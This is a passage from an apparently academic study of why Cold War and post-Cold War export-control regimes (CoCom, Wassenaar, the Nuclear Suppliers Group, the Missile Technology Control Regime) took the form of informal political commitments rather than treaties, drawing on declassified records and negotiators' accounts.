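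That confidentiality made it hard for Parliament to find out whether other members were keeping their promises. In July 1954 Harold Wilson, now in opposition, said that Soviet officials had told him Britain was "virtually the only country that is honouring this list". The minister replied that the government had no evidence of this (Hansard, 1954). Soviet officials had an obvious interest in making British exporters feel cheated, but members of Parliament could not check the claim because they could not see what other governments had licensed or which exceptions the group had approved.

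These answers prove that British ministers used CoCom's informality to protect themselves at home, but not that Britain wanted an informal body for that reason, since a government can discover such an advantage after joining. The answers also come from only one country. Governments with neutral policies or powerful left-wing oppositions had the strongest reasons to hide their involvement. They may have been even less forthcoming, and their records could show a stronger motive.

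### A secret list that outsiders could work out

By the 1970s, anyone with a copy of the American export regulations could reconstruct most of CoCom's unpublished industrial list. The US Commerce Department published every item that needed a licence and marked whether the United States controlled it alone or together with its allies. Removing the items that only the United States controlled left essentially CoCom's list. Some other members' national lists were almost identical to CoCom's. Cupitt and McIntyre used published lists and private interviews to estimate that the embargo covered 270 items in November 1951 and 149 in March 1976.

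Soviet buyers could do the same subtraction, so by then the secrecy hid little from them. It mainly concealed which governments had proposed or opposed a control or asked for an exception. Raanan, drawing on a 1979 *Foreign Affairs* article by Bingham and Johnson, explains why members wanted to keep that private. Some European governments expected criticism from the left for joining an American embargo, while the US government expected criticism for tolerating weak controls by its allies. A public record of the meetings would have embarrassed both.

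This narrows the argument that CoCom was kept informal for secrecy. A treaty body can also meet in private, but a treaty would have prevented ministers from saying, as Bottomley did, that no agreement existed. By 1954 British ministers had mostly given up that denial, yet CoCom remained informal for another forty years.

### American aid in place of legal obligation

If CoCom's members had no legal duty to follow its decisions, they must have had other reasons to comply. The Office of Technology Assessment believed that American economic power had created CoCom and held it together in its early years. It compared American aid with the trade Western Europe stood to lose, using figures from Gunnar Adler-Karlsson's history of the embargo.

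| Year | US economic and military aid to Western Europe ($ billion) | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe ($ billion) | Aid divided by trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 1951 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1953 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 1955 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The comparison probably understates Washington's leverage in 1949. The trade figures include imports as well as exports, and the embargo applied to only some of the exports, so a government that chose the aid over the forbidden sales gave up far less than $1.8 billion of business.

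In 1951 Congress turned this pressure into law with the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, usually called the Battle Act. It required the United States to stop aid to any country that exported embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. The president could continue the aid if he determined that ending it would be "clearly detrimental to the security of the United States". He then had to tell Congress, and the State Department published the products, values and destinations in an annual report.

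No president ever cut off aid under the Act. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, CoCom's exceptions procedure helped presidents avoid doing so. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for a one-time exception, which needed unanimous approval. If the United States agreed, the approved exception gave the president grounds for continuing the aid. This informal committee gave presidents a way around a rigid American statute. The absence of sanctions is therefore poor evidence that members obeyed the embargo, because it reflected American decisions as well as European conduct. The published reports may have discouraged some sales that the threat of losing aid did not.

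Aid cannot explain why CoCom lasted, because from 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than the aid, and by 1979 the office thought the leverage had disappeared. European governments and Japan still considered CoCom useful, and by then the United States had its own reasons to value a flexible arrangement. American companies led the world in computers, which CoCom controlled heavily, and the United States made about half of all exception requests. In 1978 CoCom approved 1,035 exceptions, 500 of them American.

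Washington later threatened to close its own market instead of withholding aid. Between 1980 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced machines for milling propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied computer equipment to run them. The sales broke both countries' export laws and helped the Soviet navy improve its submarine propellers. In 1988 Congress imposed retroactive sanctions, and Japan and Norway strengthened their controls. The sanctions are the kind of informal punishment that Koremenos suggests looking for when an agreement contains no formal one. They applied only to foreign firms, whereas a treaty with real penalties would have applied to the United States as well.

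According to the CIA's note, no CoCom decision was binding under international law, and members behaved accordingly. By Raanan's account, a government whose request CoCom refused could still make the sale if it judged that its national interest required it, and some governments did not submit requests that they expected to fail. When Britain decided to sell Harrier jets to China, it bypassed the committee and dealt with other governments directly. Raanan therefore seems to go too far in concluding that American pressure had turned CoCom into a "de facto binding treaty", and in suggesting that a member might be estopped from calling the embargo nonbinding, meaning that it could not go back on a position on which its partners had relied.

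### The treaty that Washington wanted in the 1980s

CoCom had become a low-level body by the 1970s, and American governments set out to revive it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. They first persuaded the other members to stop granting exceptions for listed goods bound for the Soviet Union. At the Ottawa summit in July 1981, President Reagan got the allies to agree to CoCom's first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years, according to the National Academies. The members met in January 1982.

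That same winter, after the Polish government declared martial law, the United States stopped licensing oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union and asked its allies to withhold equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The allies ignored the request, causing a serious quarrel, and Washington lifted its embargo in November 1982.

Raanan reports in a footnote that the United States tried during the 1980s to "legitimize" CoCom through a multinational treaty, but Western European delegates resisted, saying that their parliaments would not approve one. Lewis (1990), an American army major, gives a different reason in a brief passage of *COCOM*, writing that most members were not interested in a formal treaty that would give others, particularly the United States, leverage over how they dealt with exports.

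Lewis also traces the idea to a Technology Transfer Panel that began work in 1984. The panel found that companies in other CoCom countries had sold technology illegally, sometimes by accident. It recommended making CoCom a treaty body, which it hoped would give the United States more influence over enforcement abroad. It also recommended that the president be given power to restrict imports from countries that knowingly broke the embargo. Lewis places the panel "within the Armed Services". He probably means the House Armed Services Committee, since only Congress could grant the power over imports.

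Congress as a whole did not adopt the idea, and was struggling to agree even on American export controls. The Export Administration Act expired on 30 March 1984, and when House and Senate negotiators failed to agree on a replacement, the president used emergency powers to keep the controls in force. Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* (1985), a paper by a conservative think tank that wanted a harder line, described the opposing view in Washington that the United States should avoid upsetting its allies because they cooperated voluntarily. Heritage replied that the allies had joined CoCom for their own benefit and would respond to determined leadership.

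The law that finally passed, the U.S. Congress' *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985* (1985), added several aims for American negotiators in CoCom. They were to seek agreement on:

- mechanisms to improve compliance by all members
- better funding and a more professional secretariat
- uniform and adequate criminal and civil penalties
- more on-site inspections by national authorities, to check that buyers were using items as they had stated.

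A treaty might well have contained all of these, but Congress did not tell the president to seek one. The treaty proposal had therefore probably lost official support by July 1985, though the statute alone cannot show exactly when or why.

The two explanations for the European refusal are hard to separate. The claim about parliaments was plausible in 1984. According to an August press report, *Europe Chafes At U.S. Moves To Curb Exports*, West European governments had recently gone through with the deployment of American nuclear missiles, and the West German government in particular thought it had earned more freedom to trade with the East. A vote on a binding embargo would have given opposition parties another chance to attack governments for following Washington. But a delegate who objected to American leverage would also have found it easier and more polite to blame parliament. European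 cabinet papers might show which reason counted for more.

Either way, the episode counts against the most familiar account of why states avoid treaties. If the Senate had been the obstacle, the United States should have been the reluctant party, but it asked for a treaty and the Europeans refused. The episode also fits Roger's bargaining theory badly if power alone decides the result. It fits better once we consider that the Europeans were content with CoCom and could keep it as it was by doing nothing. This evidence does not apply to 1949, when Washington had far more leverage. Neither Martin's memorandum nor the State Department's 1950 paper suggests that Washington tried to use that leverage to get a treaty.

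### Wassenaar: a new regime in the old form

The end of the Cold War removed CoCom's purpose. Its members cut the lists heavily as the Warsaw Pact broke up. Fitzwater, the White House press secretary, announced that they had also agreed to keep national controls on deleted items that could help a country make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Accounts differ on who then decided to close CoCom. The American delegation to Wassenaar credited talks between presidents Clinton and Yeltsin in April 1993, while the journalist Michael Lelyveld reported that Germany had demanded the closure. The United States proposed a broader successor in mid-1993, and on 16 November the members agreed to replace CoCom.

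CoCom's members had hoped to have its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, ready by the time CoCom closed in March 1994, but it took more than two years longer. During the gap, which some people called "NoCom", each government decided for itself whether to keep the old controls. No treaty required members to maintain the embargo, but Michael Lipson reports that they continued to observe its rules.

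The main dispute was about Russia, which had contracts to sell Iran submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The United States wanted Russia to give up these contracts before it joined, and by December 1994 the talks had deadlocked. Washington reportedly pressed to start without Russia, but European governments thought a regime that excluded such a large arms exporter would be neither effective nor legitimate. They and Japan were prepared to admit Russia first and settle the Iranian sales later. The United States accepted Russian participation in late June 1995.

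Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy also met separately to work out what they would tell each other about arms sales. In early 1995 France and Russia were resisting American conditions, and smaller exporters outside these talks pressed the six to agree. Twenty-eight governments accepted a basic framework in December 1995, and 33 founded the Wassenaar Arrangement on 12 July 1996.

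Lipson asks why Wassenaar replaced CoCom and why it took the shape it did, which is a wider question than why states chose a political commitment over a treaty. He tests three explanations: shared security threats, bargaining over national interests, and ideas about how responsible states should behave. He finds some truth in each but thinks the ideas mattered more than a student of security would expect. His evidence helps explain the choice between a treaty and a political commitment mainly by showing which of the old reasons no longer applied.

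Two of the 1949 reasons for avoiding a treaty no longer applied to Wassenaar. Its members published their founding document, so they had no secret agreement to deny. They also named no target country, which removed most of the old worry about the legality of an embargo aimed at particular states. They still chose a political commitment, so neither secrecy nor doubts about legality can explain the new regime's form.

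The disagreement over Iran offers a better explanation. The founders could not agree on which countries were dangerous buyers, and Lipson sees their refusal to name any as a sign of that disagreement. A treaty that obliged members to refuse sales would have required them to agree. Wassenaar's members instead promised to exchange information and exercise restraint, and each kept control of its own export decisions. Wassenaar dropped the CoCom veto, which had let any single member, at least formally, block another's request to sell a listed item.

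The dispute over Iran explains why the founders could not agree on strict common rules better than it explains why the modest rules they did adopt were not legally binding. A binding text that required only reports on arms deliveries might have been possible, since it would not have forced Russia to cancel a sale. Habit may also have played a part. Officials from the former CoCom countries formed the core of the new regime, and they had worked for decades in an informal body that left licensing to national governments.

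## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: what declassified files show

Historians know much more about how the Nuclear Suppliers Group began than about how CoCom did, because the American and British governments have released many of the papers. William Burr edited the main American ones for the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Isabelle Anstey's 2018 article on the trigger lists covers the 1970s negotiations, and *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025) uses newly opened British files to continue the history into the 1990s. Together they show fairly clearly why the suppliers did not create an institution. France refused to, the other suppliers would not go ahead without France, and Washington did not much want one anyway.

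### A committee tied to the wrong treaty

India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. The United States had supplied heavy water, and Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

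The suppliers already had a forum, the Zangger Committee, but its job was to interpret one clause of the NPT. That clause covered materials and equipment but not technology, so the committee's list left out the know-how for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing). France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the NPT and stayed off the committee. In March 1974, two months before the Indian test, a committee of the US National Security Council warned that other suppliers might ignore the list if they feared that France would undercut them by selling the same items without safeguards.

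According to a British record quoted by Stewart, Charles Van Doren, a senior American arms control official, later told British diplomats that the explicit link with the NPT had made the committee's approach unacceptable to exporters such as France. He thought "it might have been wiser" to word the committee's conclusions more broadly and leave the treaty out.

The Zangger Committee was also informal, but that was not enough to bring France in. French officials objected to the NPT because it discriminated between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, and they did not want their export policy to depend on the treaty.

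### Kissinger's small meeting

In August 1974 Kissinger told his staff to go ahead with talks among suppliers. He did not want the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote" over a danger that threatened other countries at least as much. Later that month Iklé and Winston Lord, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, gave him two options for a conference in *Action Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. The first would include the seven main suppliers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. The second would add at least nine more countries, including India, and would attract far more publicity.

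Iklé and Lord thought that seven governments would agree more easily than a larger group and that France would be more likely to attend. Leaving out many other industrial states would also make India's absence less conspicuous. If India came, they expected it to pose as the defender of countries without nuclear technology and to block any agreement. They added that some governments were more likely to practise restraint than to promise it in public. The drawbacks were that Japan might dislike a "cartel-like" meeting and that the uninvited would resent it. Most State Department bureaus that expressed a view preferred the small conference, though the East Asian and African bureaus wanted Australia and South Africa to attend. Kissinger approved the small, "low-visibility" meeting on 7 September.

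The memorandum deals with attendance and publicity and does not discuss whether the results should be legally binding. But the decision to keep a low profile made a treaty much less likely, because seven governments could hardly have ratified one and registered it with the UN without attracting attention. Iklé and Lord did not mention the Senate or argue that an informal agreement would make the list easier to revise.

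### What France would accept

The United States sent the other suppliers five points for discussion. They covered a ban on using exports for nuclear explosives of any kind, IAEA safeguards on supplies, special restraint over enrichment and reprocessing, physical security, and stricter conditions for sales to unstable regions.

Iklé took the points to Paris in November. According to U.S. Embassy Paris' *French Views on Coordination of Nuclear Export Policy* (1974), the French did not rule out attending a conference but opposed "multinational rule-making structures" and preferred bilateral talks. The foreign ministry's director of scientific affairs, de Nazelle, was hostile to any multilateral body that would both make and apply rules. He was neutral about a "model" agreement that all exporters could use with their customers. He also disclosed that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing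 plants to Pakistan and South Korea, under IAEA safeguards.

President Giscard d'Estaing was more forthcoming when he met President Ford in Martinique on 16 December. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that he shared "the idea of participation" in principle but was wary of the mechanism because of CoCom, where one electronics sale to Poland had taken three years to get through. Kissinger replied that he had nothing like CoCom in mind. The suppliers would agree on safeguards, and each country would then make its own sales decisions. Ford said, "We want uniform rules only."

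Neither president raised the possibility of a treaty. The Americans told Giscard at the outset that they did not want a strong organisation, so France had not yet forced them to abandon a plan for one.

Over the winter French officials told the Americans that they feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear "haves". They also feared being isolated at a conference and made to look like a "renegade". According to a British telegram that Stewart quotes, France would not agree to "the creation of institutions to formalize whatever agreement might be ...". But it did plan to impose some safeguards voluntarily. *Page 36 from FCO 66751* (2023), a summary of a British file, describes how French officials privately told the Americans about them. For instance, a buyer of a French reprocessing plant would also have to put any later plant under safeguards, even one it built without outside help. The Americans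 were relieved, but decided not to brief other governments for fear of offending the French.

That episode is good evidence about the form of the agreement. On this point, France accepted the restriction but objected to being seen to accept it jointly. Unlike a treaty, a political commitment in a confidential group could meet that objection.

In April 1975 the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, agreed to attend an exploratory meeting on certain conditions. Kissinger's reply, which State Department (1975) transmitted to Paris, came close to being a founding charter. He gave these assurances:

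- Suppliers would seek "understandings by common agreement", without pressure on any one of them.
- Meetings would be "confidential and informal in character".
- Washington did not envisage a "formal institution to enforce conference decisions".
- Suppliers might be able to obtain exceptions to their commitments, or release from them.
- Decisions would not, as a general rule, be retroactive.
- The other suppliers would not discriminate against France for staying out of the NPT.

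The National Security Archive describes the fifth assurance as a promise that decisions would not be retroactive. Kissinger wrote more cautiously that specific situations might "warrant special consideration". France's unfinished deals with Pakistan and South Korea were the obvious candidates.

### Rules set at the French limit

The seven governments met in London on 23 April 1975. They agreed on most of the American points but not on how much of a buyer's nuclear industry should come under inspection. Canada wanted what it called full-scope safeguards, under which a country that imported any listed item would have to open all its nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection. France would accept safeguards only on the exported items and on whatever the buyer produced or copied from them. Its diplomats considered the Canadian proposal "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations".

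West Germany generally supported the French. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council* reports that the other suppliers, whatever their own views, would not accept stricter conditions than France did. The next American draft therefore contained the strongest conditions that officials thought France would accept. By September, Stewart reports, British officials counted four of the seven suppliers in favour of full-scope safeguards and two more who would go along if France did, but the group decided by consensus, so France could hold back the other six.

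Washington considered pushing harder, but chose not to use the means of pressure it had. In a second memorandum of the same title, written before the September meeting, Elliott and Lodal told Kissinger that the United States could probably isolate France and West Germany, but that its civilian nuclear exports gave it little leverage over either. It could have threatened to withhold other help from France, which was receiving special nuclear assistance and wanted three favours, including looser American policy in CoCom on selling reactors to the Soviet bloc. But Washington had already promised to be sympathetic to these requests to get France to the table, and Ford had personally committed himself to much of the help. Elliott and Lodal thought that threatening to withhold it would mean a major reversal of policy, and warned that a tougher line could cause the talks to collapse.

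The suppliers finished their guidelines in November 1975. Members would export listed items only under IAEA safeguards and only after the buyer's government had promised not to use them for nuclear explosives. They would show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and would consult each other on sensitive cases. The trigger list, unlike the Zangger Committee's, covered technology. The guidelines were "common policies" for each government to carry out itself, not an international agreement.

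The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines put the legal burden on recipient states. A buyer had to give a formal assurance and accept inspections under an agreement with the IAEA, while the suppliers had no legal obligations to each other.

The guidelines' wording also allowed the sales that worried Washington most. In March 1976 Sauvagnargues told Kissinger that the sale of the reprocessing plant to Pakistan was consistent with the London principles and that he saw no reason not to sign, according to an editorial note to the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976). France later cancelled the deal after direct American pressure, though the guidelines had not required it to.

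### How the secrecy failed

The seven governments could not keep the talks secret for long. Elliott and Lodal wrote in September 1975 that people already knew of the meetings and expected them to produce a ban, or severe limits, on sales of reprocessing plants. On 16 October the *Financial Times* published an article from Washington on the state of the negotiations. A British official complained to the Americans that the article could particularly damage French cooperation.

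Because of the leaks, outsiders knew that suppliers were meeting in private but could not read the rules, so they could easily suspect a cartel, as France had feared. Exporters also had to know the rules to follow them. The group wanted more members, but American officials worried that newcomers would reopen the negotiations unless the group published the guidelines first.

The group therefore gave up its secrecy in stages. A summary of the British chairman's report on the November 1976 meeting, *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy*, says that members could now disclose the group's existence and membership. They would keep its work secret until they revised the guidelines, though the British planned off-the-record briefings for selected journalists. In September 1977 the members agreed to publish the guidelines. The State Department had been reluctant, partly because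 readers would notice that they omitted full-scope safeguards, but it also wanted to dispel talk in the developing world of a "secret cartel". Fifteen governments sent communications to the IAEA, which published the guidelines in February 1978.

Publication did not end the criticism, and recipient states went on complaining about rules that they had had no part in writing.

### Thirteen years without a full meeting

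The September 1977 meeting was the last full one until March 1991. A working group met in mid-1978 to discuss equipment that was subject to several suppliers' conditions at once, and then the meetings stopped.

Stewart blames this mainly on France's refusal to accept full-scope safeguards. French officials also argued that another meeting would again make outsiders feel that the suppliers were ganging up on them. But his own evidence suggests that others shared the responsibility. In 1978 the French told Britain that they would not block a meeting if the others generally wanted one. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all favoured more meetings. President Carter, who took office in 1977, cared most about stopping reprocessing and had started a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, his senior official on nonproliferation, told Stewart that the study had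 sidelined the dispute over safeguards.

The members could easily let the group's meetings lapse because no text required them to meet. Nobody had to propose closing the group or explain why it had stopped meeting. The NPT, by contrast, required a review conference after five years. Sonnenfeldt, Lodal and Elliott (1975), in *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State*, advised Kissinger to treat that conference as primarily "a damage-limiting exercise", but the United States still had to attend it and answer its critics.

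Meanwhile, Pakistan was seeking equipment for a uranium enrichment plant, including inverters, which control the frequency of an electricity supply. Many factories use ordinary inverters, but high-frequency models can drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inverters are dual-use items and were not on the trigger list. Stewart dates British knowledge of Pakistan's interest in them to 1976, while the National Security Archive dates the discovery to 1978–79.

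In October 1978 Britain decided to require licences for inverters. It then approached five countries that it believed made them (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland) and six more that might make them. Some governments adopted controls on dual-use items over the following years, but slowly and unevenly.

Stewart thinks a group that kept meeting would probably have coordinated such controls much better. He may well be right about the 1980s as a whole, but the inverters support his view less than they first appear to. If Britain knew in 1976, it knew while the group was still meeting, and members had raised dual-use items there without discussing them seriously. Britain also had reasons to avoid the group in 1978. Its officials did not want to give Moscow, a founding member, a chance to exploit the affair in Pakistan, and they noted that France preferred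 informal approaches. Even if the group had been active, Britain might have telephoned its allies first.

In 1981 Britain took its proposal for multilateral controls on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee. British officials argued that the committee had more members, drew its authority from formal commitments under the NPT, and was harder to accuse of discrimination. They thus saw an advantage in the treaty link that Van Doren had regretted in 1975. But the committee could deal only with equipment specially designed for nuclear use, so the resulting controls were narrow.

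The Netherlands finally brought the suppliers together again in The Hague in March 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. By then France was ready to accept full-scope safeguards. A working group met four times in nine months and produced a dual-use control list. In Warsaw in April 1992, the members adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of significant new exports. They also agreed to meet at least once a year and to tell each other when they refused a licence.

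On this evidence Stewart argues that the suppliers had only an incomplete regime in the 1970s and a functional one from the early 1990s. He is persuasive about the group as an organisation. By Vabulas and Snidal's test, which requires recurrent meetings, it hardly existed between 1978 and 1991. But the guidelines the suppliers had agreed on in the 1970s remained a reference for national export policies during those years, even though the suppliers had not built a body to maintain them. George Vest, who led the American side of the talks, thought in 1976 that they had closed many loopholes in earlier nuclear agreements, though they could not stop a country from developing a weapon by itself.

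For most of its first twenty years, the group held no meetings at which rival powers could confront each other. This long gap also weakens the claim in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017), a Carnegie Endowment article, that the group successfully avoided such confrontation until the 1990s.

### Could the suppliers have had a treaty?

A treaty requiring full-scope safeguards was not achievable in 1975. France regarded the condition as the NPT under another name and would not accept it even as a political commitment, so it was even less likely to accept it by treaty.

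The other suppliers could have signed a treaty without France, but some of them probably would not have. West Germany had agreed to attend the talks only if all the key suppliers did, and American officials doubted that Japan would join without France. A treaty among the remaining four would have left out France and West Germany, the two governments then selling reprocessing plants.

The suppliers could not easily have changed the NPT either. Sonnenfeldt and colleagues advised Kissinger to resist any amendment. They wrote that the treaty gave Washington "no handle" on reprocessing, and that raising the subject at the review conference would look like an attempt to escape the American obligation to share civilian nuclear technology. France, India and Pakistan were outside the NPT, so an amendment would not have bound them.

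The remaining possibility is a modest treaty containing only what France had already accepted. This is conceivable, since France was willing to use binding agreements in nuclear trade and was requiring Pakistan to conclude one with the IAEA. But Kissinger had ruled out an enforcing institution in his letter before the first meeting. The French would very likely have refused even a modest treaty, but none of the American proposals offered them a binding text, so this was never tested.

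French records might settle the question, but a 2008 French law in effect closed the government's nuclear papers to researchers indefinitely. Historians know about French motives mostly from what French officials chose to tell the Americans and the British, and those officials had reason to stress principle and say less about sales. In Paris in 1974, they played down their commercial worries until one of them pointedly asked Iklé whether holding up a West German reactor sale was "commercial interference".

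France joined the NPT in August 1992, which removed its original objection to linking export rules with the treaty. All the group's members were then parties to it, and they had just agreed on full-scope safeguards. They still left the guidelines as a political commitment, so France's resistance can explain why the suppliers chose this form in 1975 but not why they kept it.

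## The missile regime and the Australia Group: what negotiators said

Richard Speier, one of the Missile Technology Control Regime's negotiators, set out the case against a treaty, which is missing from the American papers on the Nuclear Suppliers Group. He joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1982 to start its nonproliferation office, and spent ten years helping to design, negotiate and run the regime. He writes that the founders considered a treaty's enforcement and verification provisions and rejected them. The Australia Group's members said less about their choice in 1985, but in the 1990s they had to explain why they were keeping an informal group alongside a new treaty on chemical weapons.

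### Seven governments and a missile list

Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, lists the events that worried US officials. South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, and India tested a satellite launcher in 1980. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, explains that such programmes depended on parts and know-how from a few industrial countries. In November 1982 President Reagan therefore ordered his officials to work out controls with the other suppliers and to cover civilian rockets as strictly as military ones.

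The Americans first held talks with Britain. France, West Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan joined soon afterwards, and all seven governments first met in June 1983. They did not invite the Soviet Union, which dominated sales of complete missiles. The official explanation was that it would be simpler to begin with allies and approach others later. Bowen thinks it more likely that the Americans expected the Soviets, who profited from those sales, to be uninterested or hostile.

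According to Ozga's chronology, the seven governments reached a consensus in March 1985 and agreed to apply the restrictions before they officially took effect. The public announcement came two years later. France had delayed it while seeking American concessions over the Treaty of Rarotonga, which set up a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific, where France tested its weapons. The Canadian government dated full agreement on the guidelines to December 1986, so the 1985 consensus probably left some points unsettled.

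On 16 April 1987 the governments exchanged diplomatic notes and published their guidelines and control list. France, Italy and West Germany issued no formal statement about their participation. An exchange of notes can create a treaty if the governments intend it to, but these governments intended only a common policy that each would apply on its own.

### The threshold, and why it covers space rockets

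The negotiators based the regime's 500-kilogram payload limit on the minimum weight of a crude nuclear warhead. Bowen writes that they chose the 300-kilometre range because it matched the distances in the most compact regions where a country might use nuclear missiles, chiefly the Middle East. According to a Canadian government paper cited by Ozga, the range figure was also a convenient basis for export controls.

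Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, instead trace the range to the Soviet Scud, which experts then regarded as the least capable missile that could deliver a nuclear warhead. The explanations are compatible, but the Scud-B, which Moscow sold to several Arab countries, fell just under the limit, with a range of 280 kilometres according to Bowen.

The control list has two parts. Category I contains complete rockets and drones above the threshold, along with their major subsystems, such as rocket stages and engines. Members apply a "strong presumption" of refusal to exports of these items and never export the factories that make them. Category II contains components, materials and instruments with many other uses, which members consider case by case.

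Space rockets gave the negotiators the most trouble. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead, and space rockets and missiles use the same hardware, technology and production lines. Bowen reports that the United States needed about 18 months to persuade all its partners to control the two equally. The partners would have to extend their controls from weapons to dual-use items, and they risked damaging their own joint space projects and their relations with developing countries.

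The final rules put space rockets in Category I, but the guidelines also said that the regime was not meant to hinder national space programmes that could not contribute to nuclear delivery systems. The negotiators had not settled how far to trust a buyer's promise of peaceful use. In 1989 France planned to transfer its Viking rocket motor technology to Brazil, and a French embassy spokesman said that the regime explicitly permitted such transfers in certain circumstances. According to Ozga, British officials thought France was deliberately reading the rules loosely.

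### Speier's reasons for rejecting a treaty

Speier makes the fullest case against a treaty in *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?*, an essay he finished no earlier than July 1995. Only part of the essay is testimony about the negotiations. He says the founders rejected treaty features because missiles differ from one another and an enforcing bureaucracy would be costly. His other arguments respond to proposals for a global treaty that appeared after 1987, and the founders may or may not have shared those arguments.

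His testimony concerns "good" and "bad" missiles. A long-range missile can threaten a neighbour's cities, while an air-defence or antitank missile may help a weaker country defend itself. The founders wanted to restrict long-range missiles without stopping trade in the others, but they all share components. A guidance instrument may therefore be harmless in one sale and dangerous in another. Member governments review each case, seek assurances from the buyer's government where necessary, and exchange information "as necessary and appropriate".

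Speier doubts that a treaty could contain a phrase like that. He argues that treaty rules have to be clear enough to enforce, so discretion would require a powerful body to settle disputes. The founders knew CoCom as an example of a formal review body and did not want another "bureaucratic behemoth". Speier treats CoCom as a formal organisation, but it had no treaty either, so a regime can acquire a heavy bureaucracy without legal force.

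The Chemical Weapons Convention complicates this argument because it put both graded lists and case-by-case judgement into a treaty, in a field full of dual-use items. It sets different trade rules for different schedules of chemicals. Its parties must also ensure that toxic chemicals are transferred only for permitted purposes, which leaves each government to judge the buyer. However, governments took over a decade to agree on the treaty, and it created an inspecting organisation.

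Informal discretion also allowed lax enforcement. In the winter of 1987–88 it emerged that many West European firms were supplying Condor II, an Argentine rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 kilometres, although several of their governments had just joined the regime. Speier expects "active consultations" to keep members compliant, but in this case the United States went further and blocked the Italian company SNIA-BPD from receiving American technology until Italy addressed American concerns in April 1988. The United States later used the same discretion itself. Alberque and Wright report that it loosened its own rules alone for drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour after its partners failed to agree on a change. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* presents this as a new national approach to applying the old presumption of refusal.

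Speier next argues that a treaty seems to permit whatever it does not forbid. Negotiators usually insist on assurances that they are accepting no restraints beyond the text. If a treaty banned missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres while the regime restricted those above 300, an exporter could defend the sale of a 400-kilometre missile by pointing to the treaty, the more binding of the two rules. Speier calls this "venue shopping". He notes that Iran and other non-aligned states were already attacking the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group as inconsistent with the treaties in their fields. The danger is real if the treaty is weaker than the regime, but Speier does not discuss the option of a treaty that explicitly allows its members to be stricter.

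Inspections to verify a missile treaty could reveal the technology the treaty was meant to protect. Simple inspections cannot distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of the same components, so inspectors would need to examine designs and factories closely. They could learn how to build better missiles, and companies would worry about their commercial secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. But both already knew how to build advanced missiles, and the risk would be greater if inspectors came from countries that did not. A treaty on export licensing could avoid this risk by leaving out inspections of missile factories.

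Speier also argues that negotiations themselves hamper nonproliferation policy. The few officials who work on nonproliferation turn from reviewing exports and intelligence to drafting texts. Governments protest less about bad sales to avoid offending their negotiating partners, while exporters hurry to complete deals before new rules take effect. A hostile government can drag out the talks for years. He admits that negotiating the MTCR hampered policy in the same way, but he gives no example of a rushed sale.

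His comparison of negotiating times gives less support to informal agreements than it seems to. The MTCR took more than four years, against about seven for the NPT and over ten for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Seven allies negotiated the MTCR, while the treaties involved many more governments with more varied views, so legal form explains only part of the difference. The early start is better evidence for his view. If Ozga's chronology is right, the seven agreed to begin applying their rules 21 months after their first joint meeting, without waiting for ratification. States can also apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, but they have to agree to do so and their constitutions may limit it.

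Finally, Speier expects recipient states to demand concessions. In the NPT, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for a promise of the "fullest possible exchange" of civilian nuclear technology. He predicts that in a missile treaty recipients would ask for space-launch technology, a "Faustian bargain" that would give them the capability the treaty was supposed to deny.

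Speier's own example, Brazil, shows that an applicant can win easier terms from a regime that has no treaty. Brazil was developing a satellite launcher, the VLS, and its officials complained in the late 1980s that the MTCR had delayed the programme by several years. Until 1993 the United States had in practice expected applicants to end programmes that the regime targeted. In September of that year the Clinton administration decided that a country need give up only "offensive ballistic missiles" to join, and that Washington would then consider exports to its space programme. By 1997 Brazil was a member. Speier reasons that if Brazil could win such terms from an informal regime, India or Israel could win more from a global one. But Washington made the concession because it wanted Brazil to join, and the regime's legal form had little to do with it.

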